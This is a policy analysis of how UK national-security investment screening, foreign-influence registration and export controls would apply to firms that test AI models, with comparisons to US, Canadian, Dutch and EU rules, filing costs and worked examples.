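Suppose a foreign ministry pays a London research institute to brief MPs on AI-made disinformation. The contract requires the institute to show how easily chatbots can write false election stories, and to persuade MPs to support a law mandating labels on AI-generated video. The institute and the ministry sign it on 2 March.

The institute has to register because a ministry is a foreign power and a contract that obliges the institute to act is a direction. The briefings are communications with politicians, meant to influence how MPs act in Parliament, and no exemption applies. The institute has until 29 March to register, so it may hold its first briefing on 15 March before registering. If it holds another on 10 April without having registered, it commits a further offence.

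Telling the MPs who is paying does not remove the duty, because the exception for openly labelled work covers only public communications. If the institute instead published the same arguments in a newspaper article that made the ministry's role clear, the article would not count as political influence activity.

A less explicit contract might only ask the institute to explain the technology to MPs, without recommending anything. The institute could then argue that it was informing MPs and not trying to influence them. That argument is weak if the ministry chose the subject because a relevant bill was before Parliament. An institute that registers unnecessarily loses little except some privacy.

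The institute's employees do not have to register individually, and neither does an outside disinformation expert whom it invites to speak. An expert who knows about the ministry's role should check that the institute has registered. In a Home Office example, a foreign government department pays a charity to lobby parties about wildlife. The charity registers, but the expert it sends to the meetings does not.

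If the ministry were Russian, the institute would have to register within 10 days and before doing any of the work, including the chatbot tests it needed for its demonstration.

The rules also cover foreign officials who hide who they work for. If an embassy employee, acting in that role, told MPs he was an independent AI tester and tried to change their votes, he would commit an offence unless his government had registered the activity. He would normally not have to register if he was open about his job.

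The Home Office does not require registration under the scheme for formal responses to government consultations. The institute could therefore have sent the Cabinet Office a response on Condition B at the ministry's direction without registering, but it would have had to register if the ministry had also told it to lobby a minister about the same point.

### Funding without direction

If the ministry gives the institute an unrestricted grant, and the institute decides on its own to brief MPs, there is nothing to register. The Home Office treats money as part of a direction only when conditions require the recipient to use it in a particular way. This holds even if the institute applied for the grant, as long as the funder approves it without specific conditions on the work.

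Research grants often fall between these cases. A ministry might pay an institute to study how well chatbots write false news in English, and specify the models and the number of tests. The ministry has then directed the research, but research alone is not political influence. If the institute later briefs MPs on the findings on its own initiative, the ministry has not directed the briefing, so the political tier does not apply. The Home Office reaches a similar result for a doctoral student on a foreign government scholarship who helps a think tank present policy recommendations to the UK government.

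Under the guidance, an institute may have to register if a foreign government gives it an overall direction to promote an agenda that it cannot promote without political influence work. An institute with a standing instruction to win British support for its sponsor's AI rules would probably meet this description, even if the sponsoring ministry did not approve individual meetings.

Registration also depends on who the funder is. The EU and other intergovernmental organisations are not foreign powers under the scheme, although their member states are. Foreign state ownership alone does not make a company a foreign power. An American AI developer that paid a British evaluator to lobby against regulation would not trigger the political tier, because the developer is a private business. This scheme would therefore not reveal the payment, although the public might well want to know about it.

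Ownership also does not count as direction. If the ministry bought 30% of the institute, assuming it was a company, and left its staff alone, nothing would need to be registered. Under the July 2025 draft, however, the ministry would have to notify the purchase if the institute regularly tested chatbots for disinformation. If the ministry bought nothing but dictated the briefings, the arrangement would need to be registered, but there would be no purchase to notify.

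The political tier also does little to address the most serious worry, that a foreign state might obtain an evaluator's list of unrepaired flaws. Handing over such a list is not an attempt to influence British politics, so it would need no registration. Other parts of the National Security Act create espionage offences, including one on trade secrets, but these punish conduct after it is discovered, while screening gives officials a chance to stop a buyer before it gains access.

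### Foreign-influence registers in the United States and Canada

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 is the best-known law of this kind, and DLA Piper (2026) compares the British register to it. The American law is wider in some respects. Its "foreign principals" include foreign companies and individuals as well as governments, and acting at a foreign principal's request can be enough to make someone an agent. A person who becomes an agent has 10 days to register with the Justice Department.

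The US Foreign Agents Registration Act also exempts people engaged only in genuine academic or scientific work, which the British political tier does not. An American university group that tested chatbots with a foreign ministry's money could rely on this exemption. The institute in the example could not if it moved its briefings to Congress, because the exemption does not cover political activities on the foreign principal's behalf. A foreign AI developer that hired an American evaluator to lobby could fall under the Act, though a separate exemption often covers lobbyists who represent private companies and have registered under domestic lobbying law.

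Canada's register, in force since 4 August 2026, goes further. *Canada's Foreign Influence Registry*, a guide by the law firm Fasken, explains that people must register even if they act "in association with" a foreign state or a state-owned business without taking instructions from it. The work must relate to a political or governmental process, and covered activities include conducting surveys and sitting on panels. A Canadian evaluator that ran a joint study with a foreign state-owned company and presented it to a regulator might have to register within 14 days, although the British political tier would not cover the same project. The maximum administrative penalty is C$1 million.

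None of these registers serves the purpose of Condition B, because a hostile buyer who wanted to learn what an evaluator knew could avoid all political activity, and would probably prefer to.

### Screening in the Netherlands and the EU

The closest foreign parallel to the British proposal is a Dutch decree of 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, buyers must notify the Dutch government when they acquire or increase "significant influence" over companies active in six more fields, including AI, according to Jones Day's *Dutch FDI Screening Expands To Six New Technologies On January 1, 2027* (2026). The law applies to Dutch buyers as well as foreign ones. Significant influence starts at 10% of the votes, so an investor who took 15% of a Dutch AI company would have to notify the government, but one who took the same stake in a British company normally would not.

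The decree treats AI as a category of sensitive technology, and Jones Day describes the targets as companies "active in" it without mentioning evaluators. Whether the buyer of a Dutch evaluator must notify depends on whether testing a model counts as being active in AI. The case for including an evaluator is stronger if it also builds or modifies models than if it only puts questions to someone else's chatbot. Even if the Dutch rule covers both kinds of evaluator, it does not name testing as a separate activity, whereas Condition B does.

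The EU's current screening regulation, from 2019, lets member states decide whether to screen investors from outside the EU. It lists AI among the critical technologies they may consider, but does not define it or mention testing. In December 2025 the Council and the European Parliament reached a political agreement on a revised regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investment in a minimum set of sectors, including AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors. The announced list does not mention evaluation, so countries would have to decide for themselves whether the sale of a testing company counts as investment in AI.

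A country could reasonably interpret "AI" to include evaluators or to exclude them. Condition B has the advantage of settling this question explicitly, though its wording raises new ones, for example about chatbots in furniture shops.

### Mandatory filings in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in American businesses. It reviewed 347 transactions in 2025, up from 325 the year before, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Most investors file voluntarily, to protect themselves from a later investigation.

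Filing is compulsory in two situations, both involving businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The first is when a foreign government holds at least 49% of the buyer and the buyer gains at least 25% of the votes in the business. The second is when a foreign buyer gains control of the business, or certain rights in it such as a board seat, and the business "produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates, or develops" a critical technology that would need a US licence for export to that buyer.

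Because the compulsory rule includes the word "tests", it can cover an American testing company that makes nothing. The rule has no general AI category. Critical technologies come mostly from export-control lists, so the buyer has to check whether the technology being tested is on one. The rule would probably cover a laboratory that tests targeting software for military drones. It would not cover one that checks a public chatbot for racial bias, but that laboratory's buyer would have to notify under the July 2025 British draft.

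This approach avoids some of the trouble with Condition B because it limits the duty to sensitive technology. But it could miss evaluators of general-purpose models that no control list covers, a weakness it shares with the export-control test that Irwin Mitchell suggested for Britain.

CFIUS also treats friendly buyers differently. Investors from the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand who meet certain conditions are exempt from compulsory filings. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) sought comments on a scheme to speed up reviews for investors CFIUS already knows. The scheme resembles the investor passport that Irwin Mitchell proposed in Britain and has the same drawback for sensitive evaluators.

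### The American rule on investment abroad

The list that the BVCA wanted Britain to copy comes from the US outbound investment rule, not from CFIUS, as the association says. The U.S. Department of the Treasury published the rule in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), and it took effect on 2 January 2025. CFIUS covers foreign investment in the United States, while the outbound rule covers American investment in companies with ties to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The mistake is understandable, because the same Treasury office issues both sets of rules.

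The two systems also differ in that officials do not review outbound transactions case by case (Congressional Research Service, 2026). American investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, notifiable or neither. If it is notifiable, they have until 30 days after completion to tell the Treasury, so the filing gives officials information but no chance to approve the deal first.

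*Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sorts the AI purposes and computing thresholds on the BVCA's list into two groups. Americans may not invest in a covered company that develops an AI system for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data is mainly biological. They may invest, but must notify, if the company develops a system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots, or any other system trained with more than 10^23 operations. Investing in the developer of a general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore require notification, while investing in the developer of a DNA model trained with the same amount of computing would be prohibited.

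The BVCA's version merges the two groups and drops the 10^23 threshold. This shortens the list, but no American investor has had to follow a rule in that form.

An evaluator falls under the American rule only if it "develops" an AI system. Under the rule, developing includes any stage before mass production, such as "assembly and testing of prototypes", so an outside firm that tests an unreleased model could arguably be developing it. A firm that tests a model already on sale has a much better argument that it is not. The rule therefore appears to cover testing only as a step in making the product.

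The rule also exempts some changes that evaluators make to models. A company that fine-tunes another company's model purely for internal, non-commercial use does not normally become a developer. This would protect a non-profit laboratory that removed a model's safeguards to measure the model's knowledge of biology, but not one that fine-tuned the model to make a penetration-testing tool. A commercial evaluator's position is less clear, since it might keep the altered model to itself but sell a report based on it.

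Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a British evaluator, and an American fund wants to buy 10%. The American rule treats the evaluator as Chinese, because Chinese investors hold at least half of it. The fund can probably invest without telling anyone if the evaluator only tests public chatbots, but investing might be illegal if the evaluator tests unreleased models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Under the NSI Act, a 10% stake would not normally need notification, but Condition B would have required the Chinese group to notify before it bought its 60%.

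The list was made to address a different problem from Condition B. The Treasury worries that American investors will bring money, advice and contacts to a Chinese company that is building something dangerous, so its focus on developers makes sense. British ministers would worry that a buyer might take knowledge out of a company, and an evaluator can have dangerous knowledge without building a model. The BVCA's list omits the word "tests", which appears in the definition that CFIUS uses, so the BVCA did not really borrow that definition.

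### The plan to drop the thresholds

In December 2025 Congress passed a law that gave the outbound investment programme a statutory basis. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed on 22 October 2026, would replace the current outbound rule. The comment period ends on 7 December. According to A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the Treasury must issue final regulations by 13 March 2027, and the current rule applies until they take effect.

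The proposal would drop the part that the BVCA admired. *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the proposal would remove the AI purposes, computing thresholds and notification category. Americans could not make a covered investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system does. The Treasury's reasons are that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" and that intended uses have become harder to isolate.

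The proposal would also widen the meaning of development. A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of somebody else's model, for instance by building an agent on top of it, would count as a developer. Evaluators often write software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and lets it try again, for example to test whether it can carry out a long cyberattack. That software could count as extending the model's capability, even though the evaluator built it only to measure what the model could do. The proposal exempts off-the-shelf systems used strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes, but this exemption might not cover a company that sells its test results.

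If Treasury officials no longer trust a computing threshold they have run for almost two years, British ministers would need a good reason to adopt one now. But the Treasury's preferred solution would suit Britain badly. A flat ban on investing in Chinese AI companies mostly deprives American investors of some opportunities in one country, and the programme was already small, with only about 100 notifications across AI and semiconductors in its first 21 months. An equally broad definition in the Notifiable Acquisition Regulations would apply to buyers of British companies from every country, including Britain. It could bring back into scope the businesses that ministers promised in March 2026 to leave out, such as a retailer that builds a customer-service agent on a rented model.

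## What the duty costs

A broad rule does less harm if filing is quick and cheap, so the dispute over Condition B is partly about how much time and money filing takes. Officials have estimated the cost of the whole regime and published waiting times, and investors have published complaints. None of the figures covers evaluators separately.

### How many filings officials expect

In the July 2025 consultation paper, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, officials expected 1 to 50 fewer businesses and 1 to 10 fewer notifications a year in the AI category. That forecast counts only the users of licensed AI who would drop out. If Condition B newly covered 50 evaluators and one in five sold a large stake each year, buyers would file 10 extra notifications, enough to cancel even the largest expected reduction.

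The predicted saving of 10 filings a year is modest, at about a tenth of compulsory AI filings. According to the *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)*, officials reviewed 214 of these, including late ones, between January 2022 and March 2024, or about 95 a year. Some of the companies being bought also worked in other listed areas, such as defence, so their buyers would have had to file anyway.

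Officials expected the July 2025 proposals to result in between 10 fewer and 35 more notifications a year across all sectors. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks the AI changes are likely to have the most practical effect, while Macfarlanes' *More screenings, but fewer interventions* predicts that the reforms as a whole will increase filings. In its March 2026 reply, the government promised further AI exclusions, which should reduce filings, but gave no new estimate for AI ahead of the promised impact assessment.

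### How long buyers wait

The Investment Security Unit received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 46% more than in 2023–24, according to *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*, a summary of the official figures by the law firm Clifford Chance. Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary. The other 42 were applications to validate deals that buyers had already completed without approval.

The table uses Macfarlanes' figures. It counts notifications that officials reviewed, which are fewer than those they received.

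| Year | Notifications reviewed | Median working days to accept a mandatory notification | Median working days from then to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 766 | 4 | 28 |
| 2023–24 | 847 | 6 | 29 |
| 2024–25 | 1,079 | 7 | 29 |
| 2025–26 | 1,220 | 11 | 29 |

The wait for acceptance has nearly doubled since 2023–24 and is now more than twice the official target of five working days. The annual report's foreword, as quoted in A&O Shearman's *Business as usual*, attributes "a small increase in the time taken to accept notifications" to the rise in filings. That can't be the whole explanation, because the wait grew by one day in 2024–25, when officials reviewed 27% more notifications than the year before, and by four days in 2025–26, when they reviewed only 13% more. Perhaps staffing had fallen behind by then.

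The published waiting times are medians, so half of buyers waited at least that long. A member of the House of Lords asked the government for the average and longest waits, and a minister replied in April 2026 with the medians for 2024–25, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Investment in UK* (2026).

It is less clear how long harmless deals spend in review. Macfarlanes treats the 29 days as the median for all decisions, whether ministers clear a deal or call it in. Clifford Chance gives the same number for call-ins only. If Clifford Chance is right, clearances might come sooner. But the BVCA, which represents private investors, complained in 2025 that even clearly harmless deals wait the full 30 working days. A sensible buyer would plan for that.

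### What a filing costs

The government charges no fee for a notification, but preparing one costs money. The official impact assessment, *National Security and Investment Bill* (BEIS, 2020), was written before the Act passed. It estimated that notifying a deal involving a business with revenue below £10 million would cost the two sides a combined £3,000 to £6,000 in 2019 prices. That covers learning the rules, talking to officials beforehand and preparing the form. For a business with revenue above £36 million, the estimate for the same steps was £40,000 to £54,000.

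A call-in costs much more, and the estimate is the same for businesses of all sizes. BEIS expected a standard assessment to add £66,000 to £81,000, mostly in legal fees, and a very complex one £323,000 to £374,000.

In *National Security and Investment Bill* (2020), the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's impact assessments, called this a reasonable estimate of direct administrative costs. BEIS was more cautious, warning that its costs per case came from a small and probably unrepresentative group of businesses, whose experience was of competition reviews or other countries' screening systems. Its forecast of 1,000 to 1,830 notifications a year has held up, but the cost per filing could still be wrong.

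The BVCA reports that legal consultation typically takes 20 to 40 hours in complex cases and can take much longer after a call-in, when the parties are also likely to spend more than 20 hours dealing with officials. In most cases the parties have little or no contact with officials. The BVCA's members want fewer filings, and it does not explain how it arrived at these numbers.

Twenty hours of advice is hard to reconcile with the official estimate from BEIS, which allowed a small business at most £1,000 for outside lawyers at the notification stage. That works out at £50 an hour, far too little for a commercial lawyer. Either small deals are rarely complex or BEIS set the figure too low.

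BEIS's allowance for large businesses, £10,000 to £14,000, looks closer to the price of a filing that lawyers prepare in full. The middle of that range is £12,000 and the middle of the BVCA's range is 30 hours, which gives a rough rate of £400 an hour in 2019 prices. A large London firm may well charge more now.

The government probably has better evidence. In its 2025 consultation, it asked respondents how many staff and legal hours they spent on a notification, but it did not report their answers in its March 2026 reply.

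### A 15-person evaluator sells a 30% stake

Suppose a London firm of 15 people tests frontier models. It costs £150,000 a month to run and has £450,000 in the bank, enough for three months, or about 65 working days. An investor wants to invest in return for 30% of the shares. Under the July 2025 draft, the investor must notify the government, and the firm cannot issue the shares until ministers approve.

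Acceptance takes 11 working days and review takes 30, for a total of 41, or just over eight weeks. The firm would spend about £284,000 in that time and have £166,000 left. That leaves a comfortable margin if the investor files on the first day, but officials want to see reasonably settled terms before they accept a filing. If the two sides take five weeks to agree terms, clearance comes on the 66th working day, one day after the money runs out. If officials reject the first form after 11 days and the investor has to file again, the terms have to be ready within 13 working days for the money to last until clearance.

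The parties can draft contracts and check the firm's accounts during the review, so only part of the wait delays the investment. If that work would have taken 20 working days anyway, the duty delays the investment by 21 days, during which the firm spends about £145,000.

The filing itself costs much less. At £400 an hour, 20 to 40 hours of legal work costs £8,000 to £16,000. BEIS estimated that staff time on a small deal costs the buyer and seller £3,000 to £5,000 in total, or roughly 100 to 170 hours at its rate of £29.57 an hour for a manager. Together, legal work and staff time cost £11,000 to £21,000, which is at most three days of the firm's running costs. BEIS expected buyers to bear the larger share.

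A call-in would be far more serious, though ministers call in fewer than one in 20 notified deals. In 2025–26 the median time from call-in to clearance was 47 working days, including days when the clock was stopped. Added to the first 41, that makes 88 working days, and the firm would run out of money 23 days before clearance. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but the firm would clearly need a loan.

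The duty starts only above 25%, so the investor could buy a quarter of the shares immediately and the rest after clearance. Most of the money would then arrive on time, though ministers could still call in the first purchase if it gave the investor material influence. The founders might also borrow from existing backers. Either way, they would be negotiating against a deadline the investor knows about, and might have to accept a lower price.

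*Foreign Direct Investment (FDI) And National Security Screening*, by Gregson and Ryan, says the same sale would need no filing in Ireland if it was worth less than €2 million. Britain has no minimum value. BEIS considered exempting small businesses in 2020 but decided against it, because a small company can also pose an unacceptable risk. The March 2026 reply rejects a size threshold for data centres for a similar reason. That argument applies at least as strongly to evaluators, since 15 people can hold a great deal of sensitive knowledge about unreleased models.

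The same wait would inconvenience a firm with a year's cash but not endanger it. A young AI developer with three months' cash would be in the same position as the evaluator, because Condition A leads to the same filing and wait.

### A charity with no shares to sell

If the same 15 people worked for a grant-funded charity, the duty would rarely affect them. A foundation that gives the charity £450,000 to test models gains no control unless the grant carries voting rights or rights over the charity's capital. Without those rights, the foundation has nothing to notify and can pay as soon as the two sides agree. The charity could have the same running costs as the firm and do equally sensitive work.

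The duty could still apply if another organisation took the charity over by becoming its only member. It might also apply by accident if one of four members with equal votes resigned. On a literal reading of the thresholds, the other three would each gain control because their share of the votes would rise from 25% to a third. A charity with many members would avoid this problem.

The cost of Condition B would fall mainly on evaluators that raise money by selling shares. Founders might seek grants instead, but grants are not always available and seldom pay for rapid growth.

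### Costs that the estimates leave out

The official figures do not count unnecessary filings separately. The BVCA says that parties often notify when they don't need to because they are unsure of the rules. When the government asked in late 2023, 55% of respondents understood which activities brought a company into scope and 25% did not. The 2024 review shows that officials rejected 74 forms in the regime's first 27 months. Eighteen of those were voluntary filings that should have been mandatory, so those parties had underestimated their duty to notify.

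On BEIS's figures, a needless filing costs the parties £3,000 to £6,000 if the business is small, and costs the government another £2,000 to £3,000 to screen. Twenty a year would cost at most £180,000 in total. But needless filings would join the same queue as all the others. If furniture chains had to file because they check their chatbots, officials might take longer to accept the filing for a frontier-model tester that was running out of money.

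Vague wording also costs businesses money when they do not file. BEIS expected investors to study the rules for between 6,340 and 14,480 deals a year, several times the number it expected them to notify. This reading made up about two-thirds of its estimated cost to business. Reed Smith argued in its consultation response that the regulations are so technical that most businesses will still need a lawyer to tell whether they must notify. The buyer of a benchmark company might pay for that advice, find that the law is unclear, and then pay for a filing as well.

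Evidence that screening deters investors is weak, and none of it concerns evaluators. The 20 investors interviewed in research for the 2020 impact assessment did not see screening as a major factor in their decisions as long as the rules were clear and predictable, but they regarded systems based on "political" decisions as a significant barrier. Spacie argues in a commentary for RUSI that screening in Britain remains hard to predict under the Burnham government.

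The BVCA is more pessimistic. Asked how its members' approach to investment had changed, it chose "Invest less", but it gave no figure for investment lost. It also argued that American filings were falling each year while British ones rose, but the American caseload rose in 2025. The British total is still nearly four times as high, although much of the gap exists because the UK also screens domestic buyers. UK-linked buyers were involved in 72% of the notifications that officials accepted in 2025–26.

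The duty would harm AI safety most by reducing the number of independent testers, but there is no direct evidence of this. The BVCA warns that delay can cause a start-up to struggle or, in the worst case, collapse, but it names no company that has done so. The worked example shows how this could happen to an evaluator that started looking for money too late. More likely, some founders would sell to a buyer with enough cash to lend them money during the review, and that buyer could well be a large AI developer or consultancy. The firm would survive but lose its independence. So few organisations test unreleased models that losing even one or two in this way would matter, and a count of notifications would not reveal the loss.

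## What the duty would catch and what it would miss

The burden of filing is harder to accept because a hostile state could learn what an evaluator knows without controlling it. The state could buy a copy of the evaluator's list of unrepaired flaws, hire the researcher who compiled it, or commission the next round of tests. Nobody would have to notify ministers of any of these, even if Condition B became law as drafted.

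### Seven routes to an evaluator

The table applies the July 2025 draft, as if it were in force, to a British company that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It leaves out theft and bribery, which criminal law covers.

| Route | What a hostile party could gain | Mandatory notification? | Call-in? | Export controls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake above 25% | A continuing supply of results; influence over testing | Yes | Yes | Only on listed technology sent abroad |
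| Stake of 25% or less | Some influence; perhaps regular reports | Not normally | Yes, if it brings material influence | Only on listed technology sent abroad |
| Purchase or licence of assets | Test materials, software, records of flaws | No | Yes | Only on listed technology sent abroad |
| Hiring staff | Skills and memory of past results | No | No | Only if staff send or take listed technology abroad |
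| Testing contract | Results; leverage over an evaluator that needs the income | No | Only if it brings rights over assets or material influence | Only on listed technology sent abroad |
| Grant | Leverage; perhaps rights over the results | No | Only if it brings rights over assets or material influence | Only on listed technology sent abroad |
| Publication | Whatever the evaluator publishes | No | No | Rarely, because public information is mostly exempt |

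The duty would cover one of the seven routes, but this is less of a weakness than it sounds because some routes are more useful than others. A researcher who changes jobs, for example, takes only what they remember of last spring's models.

Ministers have called in stakes too small to trigger the duty to notify. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022, last updated April 2026) includes orders on a 24.5% stake in the telecoms group BT and a 12.93% stake in Paragraf, which makes graphene electronics. An investor with 20% of an evaluator might get a board seat, a say over the testing budget and monthly reports on what the latest models can do. If it got only the reports, it would have no influence over the evaluator's policy, and ministers could call in the deal only by arguing that the right to the reports was itself an asset.

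Two investors could also take 20% each and agree to vote together. The Act treats each of them as holding the combined 40%, so they would have to notify, but officials might never learn of the agreement.

Asset deals are the largest gap. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* counts "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value as assets, provided they have a connection with the UK. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it, so a licence is enough. An evaluator could license its whole library of biology tests to a foreign company, keep its own copy and carry on trading, and neither side would have to notify anyone.

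Ministers can call in such deals and have done so. The UK Government list includes orders on assets belonging to the University of Southampton and on know-how about SCAMP, a type of vision sensor. The Versarien deal, the only one that ministers prohibited in 2025–26, was a joint venture that would have moved graphene technology and intellectual property to a Chinese investor, according to Katten. The official list appears to record it as an acquisition of "tangible and intangible assets". If so, the buyer did not have to notify it.

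Screening would miss almost all hiring, because the Act covers organisations and assets, and an employee is neither. Suppose a foreign rival hired five of the 15 people at a small testing firm. The firm would lose a third of its capacity, and the rival would learn which attacks had worked on which models. Confidentiality clauses would still bind the five, but the firm could enforce them only if it found out that one of them had talked. If the rival also took a licence for the firm's software, ministers could call in the licence but could not stop the hiring.

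Whether testing contracts and grants are covered depends on their terms. A client that commissions tests normally gets the right to use the results, so on a literal reading of section 9 ministers could probably call in a great many ordinary contracts, though hardly any client would think of filing. A contract can also give a client influence over an evaluator's policy. The UK Government list includes the rights that the Emirates Telecommunications Group gained under a "strategic relationship agreement" with Vodafone, and an evaluator could sign a similar agreement with a large customer. A client that pays 70% of an evaluator's bills is harder to catch, because it can influence testing without acquiring any formal right.

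Ministers cannot call in an unconditional grant. If a foreign government directs the work, the recipient may have to join the foreign-influence register, but registering would not stop the work.

None of these powers requires an evaluator to get a paper cleared before publishing it. A published paper gives hostile readers the same information as everyone else, including the developer who can repair any flaw it describes.

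### What export controls add

Export controls apply to what leaves the country, whoever owns the company that sends it. Under the Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use rules kept from EU law, an exporter needs a licence to send listed military or dual-use goods, software or technology abroad, including by email. Selling a London evaluator's shares to a foreign buyer is not an export. If the new owner then tells staff to send test results to its head office abroad, the evaluator needs a licence only if the results contain something on the lists.

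The export-control lists probably cover some evaluation material, since they include software for creating or delivering tools that break into computers, as well as technology for producing certain toxins and weapons. A list of ways round a chatbot's safeguards would probably still not be covered, which was the weakness of Irwin Mitchell's export-control test.

The proposed changes to the lists would not help much here. *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), published in October, proposes updating the controls on chip-making equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, with the changes expected to take effect in early December. It does not mention AI evaluation.

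Export controls, unlike investment screening, can catch an employee who emails listed files to a new employer in another country. But with narrow exceptions for weapons of mass destruction, they do not stop a foreign owner's representative from reading the same files in the evaluator's London office. Investment screening deals with that problem better, because ministers can approve a sale on condition that the buyer cannot see certain files.

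### What ministers did in 2025–26

Ministers called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals that officials reviewed in the year to March 2026, or 4.4%. They also called in six deals that nobody had notified, making 60 in all. Macfarlanes sets these figures beside those for earlier years:

| Year | Notified deals called in | Unnotified deals called in | Abandoned after call-in | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
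| 2022–23 | 55 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 2023–24 | 37 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 2024–25 | 49 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| 2025–26 | 54 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Eight of the nine final orders in the last year let the deal go ahead on conditions, and the ninth was the graphene prohibition. Ministers cleared 44 other deals after calling them in. If abandoned deals count as interventions, ministers intervened in about 1% of the deals they looked at, down from 3.4% in 2022–23.

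The conditions would suit an evaluator fairly well. Katten lists commitments to keep capabilities and supply in the UK, information-security controls, and limits on transferring intellectual property or data. For a testing firm, the last two could mean keeping some files from the buyer and asking permission before moving the test library abroad.

AI accounted for 7% of call-ins, down from 21% the year before and 15% in 2023–24, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That is roughly four deals, compared with about 12 the year before. With numbers this small, a swing of that size in one of 17 areas is not very surprising, though Baker McKenzie may be right that such shifts are an early sign of changing government priorities. One deal can also count under several areas, so ministers may have called in some of the four for reasons unrelated to AI. No final order that year fell within the AI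 category.

Officials also identified 42 suspected offences of completing a notifiable deal without approval, about one for every 27 mandatory filings (1,135 in total). A&O Shearman puts the previous year's figure at 60. Officials imposed no penalties for the 42 and accepted assurances that the buyers had taken steps to avoid repeating the mistake. According to White & Case's *UK FDI*, which counts 43 suspected offences, the government has not imposed a penalty for a missed filing since the regime began in January 2022.

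Leniency makes sense if most of the offenders were careless. A British group that moves a subsidiary from one holding company to another and forgets to file has not endangered anyone. The same number of buyers, 42, applied for retrospective validation that year, and the two groups probably overlap, which suggests that many offenders reported themselves. But a buyer who deliberately hides a purchase now has four years of evidence that officials rarely punish anyone. Most buyers probably worry more about the deal being void than about a fine.

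### Why the figures cannot show deterrence

A year when the rules deterred hostile buyers and a year when none were interested would look the same in these statistics, because neither would produce a filing. A fall in final orders is therefore ambiguous. Macfarlanes suggests that the current political climate may have made risky buyers reluctant to try. It also asks whether the system is collecting too many harmless deals, which could be true as well.

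The share of call-ins involving Chinese buyers fell from 41% in 2023–24 to 32% and then 30%. Baker McKenzie thinks the regime may have reduced Chinese investors' appetite for British deals, which would be a form of deterrence. Chinese controls on investment abroad, American pressure or a weaker Chinese economy could also have reduced it. Separating these causes would require data on deals that investors considered and dropped, which they seldom publish.

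The number of abandoned deals helps a little. In 2025–26, parties dropped four deals after call-in, mostly in advanced materials, defence and academic research, according to Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report*. Some presumably expected a refusal, while others may have lost patience or money. Mondaq complains that the government's annual report doesn't explain what worried ministers in particular cases. Without that, an outsider cannot tell whether dropping a deal avoided a danger or lost a good investment.

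Officials originally expected about 100 call-ins a year, but the average has been about 55, according to Mondaq. The gap could reflect deterrence, or the danger may have been exaggerated.

The figures also don't count evaluators separately, because the AI category covers everything from face recognition to warehouse robots and the law does not yet name evaluation. Even if officials started counting them, the numbers would be too small to interpret for years. Suppose Condition B produced ten filings a year, as in the earlier example of 50 evaluators. At the average rates for all deals, ministers would call in one evaluator about every two years and intervene in one about every ten years. If evaluators were five times as risky as the average target, ministers would still intervene only once every two years. A minister who introduced the duty in 2027 would probably have no statistical evidence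 of its worth by 2032, whether or not it worked.

Individual cases are therefore more informative than totals, but the public seldom hears about a case that ends in clearance, even after a five-month assessment.

### Two recent sales

Accenture's purchase of Faculty, announced in January 2026, is the clearest recent sale of a British company that tests frontier models. Tech.eu describes Faculty's work for developers, and eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* reports that Faculty also carries out baseline safety assessments of general-purpose models with AISI. A hostile owner of such a company could learn how a government body tests models and what the tests found.

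Nothing public seems to show whether anyone notified the government of Accenture's purchase of Faculty. The UK Government's list of orders had none on Faculty by 22 April 2026, but officials might have cleared the deal within weeks, called it in and cleared it later, or still been reviewing it. Accenture might have concluded that it did not need to file, although that seems unlikely. Faculty develops AI software as well as testing other people's, and it works for the government, so its buyer may have had to notify under the 2021 rules.

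Under the July 2025 draft, Faculty would clearly meet Condition A because it sells an AI product, Frontier, which it has deployed with Accenture for drug companies such as Novartis. Condition B would therefore not have affected whether Accenture had to file. It might have drawn officials' attention to the testing work, but a competent official would have noticed it anyway.

The other candidate, Logically, assessed disinformation. It combined human fact-checkers with AI software, raised just under £30 million and became one of Britain's largest fact-checking businesses. It sold its tools to governments and online platforms, according to its *Report March 2025* (2025), and ran fact-checking through a subsidiary, Logically Facts. The Daily Telegraph reported in 2023 that the British government had paid Logically more than £1.2 million to analyse disinformation online.

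Logically went into administration in July 2025 after losing contracts with Meta and TikTok. UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that Kreatur bought Logically's core technology, brand and key assets. Ashwin Kumaraswamy, a former director of Logically and one of its early investors, runs Kreatur. The deal kept more than 50 full-time jobs, and there is no sign that the buyer posed any risk.

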